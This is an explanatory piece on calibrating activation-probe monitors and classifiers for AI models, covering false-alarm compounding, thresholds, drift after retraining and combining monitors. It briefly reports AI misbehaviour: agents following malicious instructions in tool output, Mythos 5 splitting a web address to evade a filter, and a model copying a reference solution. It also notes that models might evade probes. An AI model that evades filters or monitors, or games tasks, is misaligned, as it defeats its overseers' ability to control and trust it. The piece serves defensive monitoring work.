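An AI agent may take many steps to complete one task, and a monitor can raise a false alarm at each step. Gao calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% per step becomes 40% over ten independent steps and 64% over twenty. With 20 independent probes, each with a 1% false-alarm rate per step, ten steps give 200 chances for a false alarm, and 87% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one. Staff review tasks rather than steps, so engineers should record the highest reading in each harmless task and use those values to set the threshold.

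Gao's experiments show that a monitor with a good AUROC can still miss many cases. A monitor that combined activations with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957 for high-stakes requests. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected 64% of these requests. Another had an AUROC of 0.935 for predicting refusals and detected 72% of them. Adding activations helped, since a monitor using only the text detected 38% of the high-stakes requests and 61% of the refusals.

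Results were worse for agents. Gao tested how well probes could predict whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Each case was ten attempts at the same task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across single attempts, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. For the main monitors, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate gave 19% to 20% on new tasks. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap this large, so the new tasks probably differed from those used to set the thresholds.

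### Thresholds in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of errors, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests and 5 for missed attacks, instead of fixing a false-alarm rate. With these weights, lowering the threshold to catch another 5% of attacks is worthwhile only if it adds false alarms on less than 0.5% of ordinary requests.

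The probe selected for further experiments had very different error rates on different kinds of text at the same threshold.

| Type of text | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarm | 0.7% |
| Harmless long prompts | False alarm | 1.2% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% |
| Harmless conversations about security | False alarm | 11.5% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% |
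| Attacks spread over a conversation | Miss | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | Miss | 42.5% |

A threshold's false-alarm rate depends on the traffic it is applied to. If a cyber probe has a false-alarm rate of 1% on general traffic, security professionals who use the model will trigger false alarms much more often than other users.

Long prompts cause a further problem for probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens. One such probe gave false alarms on 1.1% of ordinary short requests but on 82% of harmless long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens before taking the maximum, so a single odd token has less influence.

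Kramár and colleagues also tested a system with two thresholds on the probe's score. It accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to classify. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes a similar arrangement and concludes that its best probe can't work alone where false alarms directly affect users. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that probe detected 43% of high-stakes interactions, and the best language model detected 55%. As a first filter, the probe could run at a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, because a false alarm would then only trigger a second check.

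The researchers' filter sends the language model the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median. They used the median because the probe's probabilities were imperfectly calibrated, so a fixed score of 0.5 didn't reliably mark the boundary. The median suits their test data, half of which was high-stakes. If only 1% of real traffic is high-stakes, the median will fall among ordinary harmless texts, and the filter will send those for checking instead of the doubtful ones. Engineers would have to centre the filter on a much higher percentile.

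Both of these systems look for one kind of risk. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that extending its probes to other harms, such as help with biological weapons, will take suitable training data, clear policies and separate evaluations for each harm. A company that does this will have several well-tested probes, but it will still need to correct for their combined false-alarm rate.

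### Flags for the top few per cent

System cards also use percentiles to show readers where to look. The Mythos Preview card highlights the words in a response where certain sparse autoencoder features were above their 95th percentile. Features related to faking emotions and hiding struggles were active where the model wrote about "performing contentment". Anthropic cautions that the activity may reflect only the literal meaning of the text.

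A percentile flag doesn't show that anything is wrong. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of similar responses, each feature will highlight about 5% of words on average, even when every response is harmless. With three independent features, about 14% of words will have at least one highlight. Flags are more informative when researchers count what the flagged text contains. In the June card, Anthropic took the 5% of Mythos 5's sentences with the highest sadness readings. Statements about not remembering conversations were 8.5 times as common in those sentences as in the responses overall. This comparison uses only sadness readings, so it doesn't depend on how they compare with joy readings.

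Anthropic also used rankings to monitor training. It ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), emotions and other concerns on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training. An AI system grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and staff reviewed the most concerning ones. Reviewing only the top of a ranked queue lets a team set its workload directly, without choosing a threshold. But if several probes share a queue ranked by raw readings, the probe whose readings have the widest spread will fill most of the places. Reserving some places for each probe avoids comparing scores between probes.

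### After the model changes

A small shift in readings can greatly change how often a set of alarms goes off. Suppose retraining raises every probe's readings on harmless texts by half a standard deviation. An alarm set to go off on 1% of harmless texts will now go off on 3.4% of them. For 20 independent probes, the share of harmless texts that set off at least one alarm rises from 18% to about 50%, even if every probe still ranks texts as well as before. Tsatsos found that probes carried over to distilled models kept their AUROC but flagged many more benign prompts at the same threshold.

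The easiest repair is to run the harmless reference texts through the new model and recalculate the averages, standard deviations and thresholds. Engineers then need some labelled examples of the real problem to check how many the probes still detect. If the probes no longer rank texts well, a new threshold won't help and the engineers have to retrain them. Even a few new examples may help considerably. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting to the artificial training data improved performance.

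If a new model represents more anger on ordinary text than the old one did, recalculating the average and setting it to zero hides the increase on a dashboard. Keeping the old zero leaves the increase visible but mixes it with any shift in offset unrelated to anger. A dashboard can show both versions and mark the date of the model change, but distinguishing a real increase in anger from an unrelated shift requires behavioural tests.

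Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder, because the probe's direction has no fixed meaning in that model. The probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* apply one fixed policy to one target model, and it is an open question whether they transfer to other deployed systems.

### When two instruments disagree

A probe and a language model may classify the same text differently. Suppose that 1% of texts are high-stakes, that the probe detects 43% of them and the language model 55%, and that each has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that a text is high-stakes, given both classifications, is as follows.

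| Flagged by | Chance that the text is high-stakes |
|---|---|
| Both | 96% |
| Language model only | 24% |
| Probe only | 16% |
| Neither | 0.3% |

A text that only the probe flags is still about 16 times as likely as the average text to be high-stakes, so letting the language model cancel the probe's alarm would waste information. In practice, the probe and the language model probably make some of the same errors, which would make their agreement less conclusive than the table suggests. But their errors don't overlap completely, since combining the probe with a language model improved the results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* even when the language model was the weaker of the two.

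That system averaged the probe's and the language model's scores for the cases it sent on, which assumes the scores have comparable scales. If the language model's scores are mostly near 0 or 1 and the probe's are mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, the language model's score will nearly always determine whether the average is high or low. Calibrating both scores on the same labelled texts first would prevent this.

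The model's actions can sometimes settle a disagreement. For the June card, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short text descriptions, and looked for cases where these conflicted with the model's stated reasoning. In one test, the rules forbade direct internet access, and Mythos 5 wrote that it was checking whether the network was reachable. The tool's description was of a trick to get past the web address filter. Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate, so its description alone would be weak evidence. But the model's command had split the address into pieces the filter wouldn't recognise, which supports the description. Disagreements about emotions are harder to resolve because there is often no action to check.

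### Design rules

- **State the comparison in words.** For the tenant's letter, a display could read "angrier than 84% of ordinary texts, more formal than 95%", assuming normal distributions. Changing the zero point reversed the signs of Mythos Preview's sadness and joy, so a bare number is not enough.
- **Measure false alarms separately for each type of work.** In Gao's tests of agents, a text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace.
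- **Choose probes by how many cases they catch at the false-alarm rate you will use.** Gao retrained a refusal probe to focus on low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at 5% made detection worse, so engineers should test each target rate.
- **Leave an alarm off until there are enough harmless cases to set it.** In a test of web-browsing agents, Gao had 23 independent harmless cases, when even a 10% threshold takes 29. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.87 but no usable threshold. A dashboard should show such an alarm as not yet set, because a row of zeros would look like good news.
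- **Set false-alarm rates according to what the errors cost.** In their overall error measure, Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary requests 25 times as heavily as those on harmless questions that resemble attacks. A company with 20 probes could likewise give more of its false-alarm allowance to deception than to rudeness.
- **Don't take a probe's name as the diagnosis.** One of Anthropic's probes for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 had copied a reference solution from the project's history. Reviewers should read the whole transcript, not just look for boredom.
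- **Be careful about training a model on its monitors' scores.** Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that its probes uncovered, but never used the scores as a direct training signal. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, whether probes would still work against a model that tries to evade them is an open question, particularly if training optimises their scores.
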